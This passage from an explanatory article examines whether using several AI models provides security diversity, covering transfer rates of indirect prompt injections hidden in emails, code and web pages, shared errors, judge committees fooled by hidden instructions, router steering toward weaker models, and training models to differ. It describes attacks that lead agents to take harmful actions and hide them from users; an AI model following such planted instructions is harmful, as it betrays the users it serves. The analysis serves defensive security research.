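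*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition in which participants hid instructions in emails, code and web pages. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also hid it from the user. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The organizers then ran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models in the competition and two others.

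| Attacks that had worked on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Not a transfer | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | 12–69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | More than 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on more vulnerable models |

Attacks usually transfer from the most robust model to weaker ones, but rarely from a weak model to a strong one. The rates in the top row are high even compared with repeating an attack on the same model, which on many models succeeded only about half the time or somewhat more.

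Suppose a developer lets Claude Opus 4.5 act only if a second model also approves, and attacks on the second model succeed 5 percent of the time. If the two models failed independently, the second would stop 95 percent of the attacks that got past Opus. At the measured transfer rates, it would stop only 19 to 56 percent. Adding Opus as a check on a weaker model helps far more, but the developer could get most of that benefit by using Opus alone.

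Only 44 attacks in the transfer test came from Opus, so the top row is less certain than the size of the competition suggests. Participants could also try an attack on one model and adapt it for another, which favors attacks that work on many models. This bias matters less for judging security, because a real attacker can do the same.

One group of 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models, including models from different companies. Of the 2,679 attacks in the transfer test, 16 percent worked on Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model that had not been in the competition, compared with 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

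*CounterSteer* (2026) tested OpenAI's gpt-oss and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B with attacks that people had developed against other models. If the two models had failed independently, about 8 attacks would have worked on both, but 62 did. That is almost eight times the prediction, not far from the factor of ten that Knight and Leveson found for programs written by students. Nearly all the successful attacks were of one type, text that imitates the format of a conversation or of a command to a tool.

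### Models that agree on the wrong answer

Models also share mistakes when nobody is attacking them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used multiple-choice tests to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer. They counted only questions that both models got wrong, because two accurate models will agree on the right answers.

| Test | Models | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
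|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Even unrelated models would tend to choose the same wrong answer if it looked plausible, so a rate of shared errors above chance doesn't prove that the models got their mistakes from a common source. But the cause matters little to someone relying on a second model to catch the first one's errors.

Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when their developers and designs differed. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, which have no publicly known connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Replacing the members of an ensemble with more accurate models may therefore make the group less diverse.

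Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each company interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 companies ranked applicants independently, 0.75^20 of the applicants, or 0.3 percent, would get no interview. When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent got none, so assuming independence underestimates the share by a factor of more than 60. The same arithmetic applies to an attack that has to fool 20 models.

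A developer who wants different models therefore needs a better guide than which company made them. Helm and colleagues compared 79 models' replies to the same questions, then predicted each model's susceptibility to jailbreaks from the models with the most similar replies. The task was to pick out the most susceptible quarter, where guessing would score about 0.25 and a perfect ranking would score 1. With 50 questions, the best version scored 0.94, but much of that score came from counting how many of the questions had worked as attacks on each model. With five questions, counting scored 0.59 and the similarity method scored 0.67.

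Even replies to harmless questions helped predict the overall success rate of attacks on a model. Models that behave alike thus tend to be about equally easy to attack, but the study doesn't establish that the same attacks work on each.

### Committees of judges

Developers often use a language model to grade text from people or other models, and an author can hide instructions in the text to raise the grade. Maloyan and Namiot (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested committees of three, five and seven judge models that decide by majority vote. Committees of models with different designs resisted attacks better than committees of identical models.

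*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* (Maloyan, 2026) reports that the most effective attack succeeded 73.8 percent of the time against Gemma 3 4B acting as a judge, but only 19.3 percent of the time against a mixed committee of seven judges. Part of the improvement comes from using stronger judges, since the same kind of attack succeeded only 45.7 percent of the time against GPT-4 alone.

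The committee did better than a simple majority vote would suggest. Maloyan appeals to Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that its members judge independently and each is right more than half the time. If an attack fools each member half the time, a larger group doesn't help. For a majority of seven independent judges to be fooled by only 19.3 percent of attacks, each judge would have to be fooled by only about 35 percent. Yet Maloyan and Namiot found that 50.5 to 62.6 percent of successful attacks also worked on other models.

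The combining rule may account for some of the gap. The committees in the 2025 paper needed 60 percent agreement to reach a decision. Four votes out of seven are 57 percent, so an attacker would need five. If each judge independently fell to half of the attacks, five or more would do so 23 percent of the time, which is close to the reported result. But the vote would split four to three 55 percent of the time, and the committee would then reach no decision. This stops the attacker but also leaves an honest author without a grade.

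This can't be the whole explanation, because with five judges 60 percent is an ordinary majority, and Maloyan reports a drop of at least 47 percentage points for committees of five to seven. An attacker who used the whole committee's votes as feedback when searching for texts would probably do better than these figures. The defender has to run every judge on every text, so the computation required grows in proportion to the size of the committee.

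### Picking a model at random

An option that takes less compute is to keep several models ready and pick one at random for each request. Only one model has to process the request, and the attacker doesn't know which. This applies moving-target defense to models. *Learning Effective Strategies for Moving Target Defense with Switching Costs* (2023) studies the same choice for web applications, as a game in which the defender switches between configurations at a cost and the attacker tries to anticipate the next one.

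A small example shows when random switching helps. Suppose a developer has models A and B, and the attacker has two texts.

| | Success on A | Success on B | Average if the software picks A 5 times in 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text 1 | 80% | 10% | 39% |
| Text 2 | 10% | 60% | 39% |
| Text 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An attacker who has only the first two texts would succeed 80 percent of the time if the developer always used A and 60 percent if the developer always used B. Random switching lowers the rate to 39 percent, whichever of the two texts the attacker sends. But if the attacker also finds the third text, which works equally well on both models, switching can't bring the rate below 50 percent. The competition results suggest that such texts are common.

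Even in the best case, a choice among a few models adds little entropy. If every attack worked on exactly one of three models, choosing a model at random for each request would provide 1.6 bits, and an attacker who tried the same text five times would succeed at least once 87 percent of the time. Matching the 16 bits of randomness that failed to protect Apache in 2004 would take 65,536 models with no weakness in common.

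Switching between models would also give users better answers at some times than at others, and the developer would have to test each model and keep it loaded. Security would also vary from model to model. In the 2026 competition, choosing evenly between Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro would have given attacks an average success rate of 4.5 percent per attempt, nine times the rate for Opus alone.

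Many companies already use several models, but they don't choose among them at random. A program called a router reads each request and sends easy ones to a cheaper model. *RerouteGuard* (2026) warns that an attacker can add text that makes the router choose a weaker model, so the system becomes about as easy to jailbreak as its weakest model. Choosing at random would at least prevent attackers from steering the choice, but it would give up the savings that justify the router.

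### Training a model to be different

If models resemble each other by default, a developer could try to train them to be less similar. Wertheizer and colleagues' method, AnchorRep, trains a small addition to one model to reduce its similarity to another model, the anchor. Similarity is measured by comparing how the two models arrange the same set of harmful requests in their representations. The score is near 1 if both models place the same requests close together and the same requests far apart, and near 0 if the arrangements are unrelated. Other parts of the training encourage refusals and keep answers to ordinary requests unchanged.

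Wertheizer and colleagues tested it on five open models with 2,000 GCG attacks built on 20 models. On Mistral, the most vulnerable, the attack success rate fell from 36 to 1.1 percent. The rate did not exceed 1.1 percent on any of the other four, and it fell to zero on two of them. Training needed only 30 harmful requests and 15 to 30 minutes on one graphics processor, so repeating it would take little compute.

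One of the paper's comparisons complicates this explanation. When Mistral was trained without the part of the method that makes it differ from the anchor, none of the transferred attacks worked either. But its refusals of harmless requests that merely sound dangerous rose by 32 percentage points, compared with 4 under the full method. In this test, then, the rest of the training was enough to stop the attacks, and training for difference mainly limited needless refusals.

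Attacks built directly on the protected models were harder to stop. Across five kinds of attack and five models, the method lowered the success rate in 21 of 25 cases. Rewording the request still succeeded 42 percent of the time on Llama 3, down from 50 percent. Attacks that directly alter the model's internal numbers worked 40 to 88 percent of the time on the two largest models, though an attacker needs the weights to carry them out.

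Some of the protected models' answers to harmful requests look compliant but are useless, such as instructions for a device that doesn't exist. Wertheizer and colleagues count these as successful defenses. A developer may find this acceptable when the requester is malicious, but for a user with a legitimate question, an invented answer would be worse than a refusal.

All copies of a protected model are still identical, so an attack that works on one works on the rest. To protect a population, a developer would have to train many versions that differ from one another as well as from the anchor. Wertheizer and colleagues retrained each model with other sets of 30 harmful requests, and attacks succeeded about as rarely as before. But similar success rates don't show whether an attack that works on one version fails on the others, which is what their users would need.
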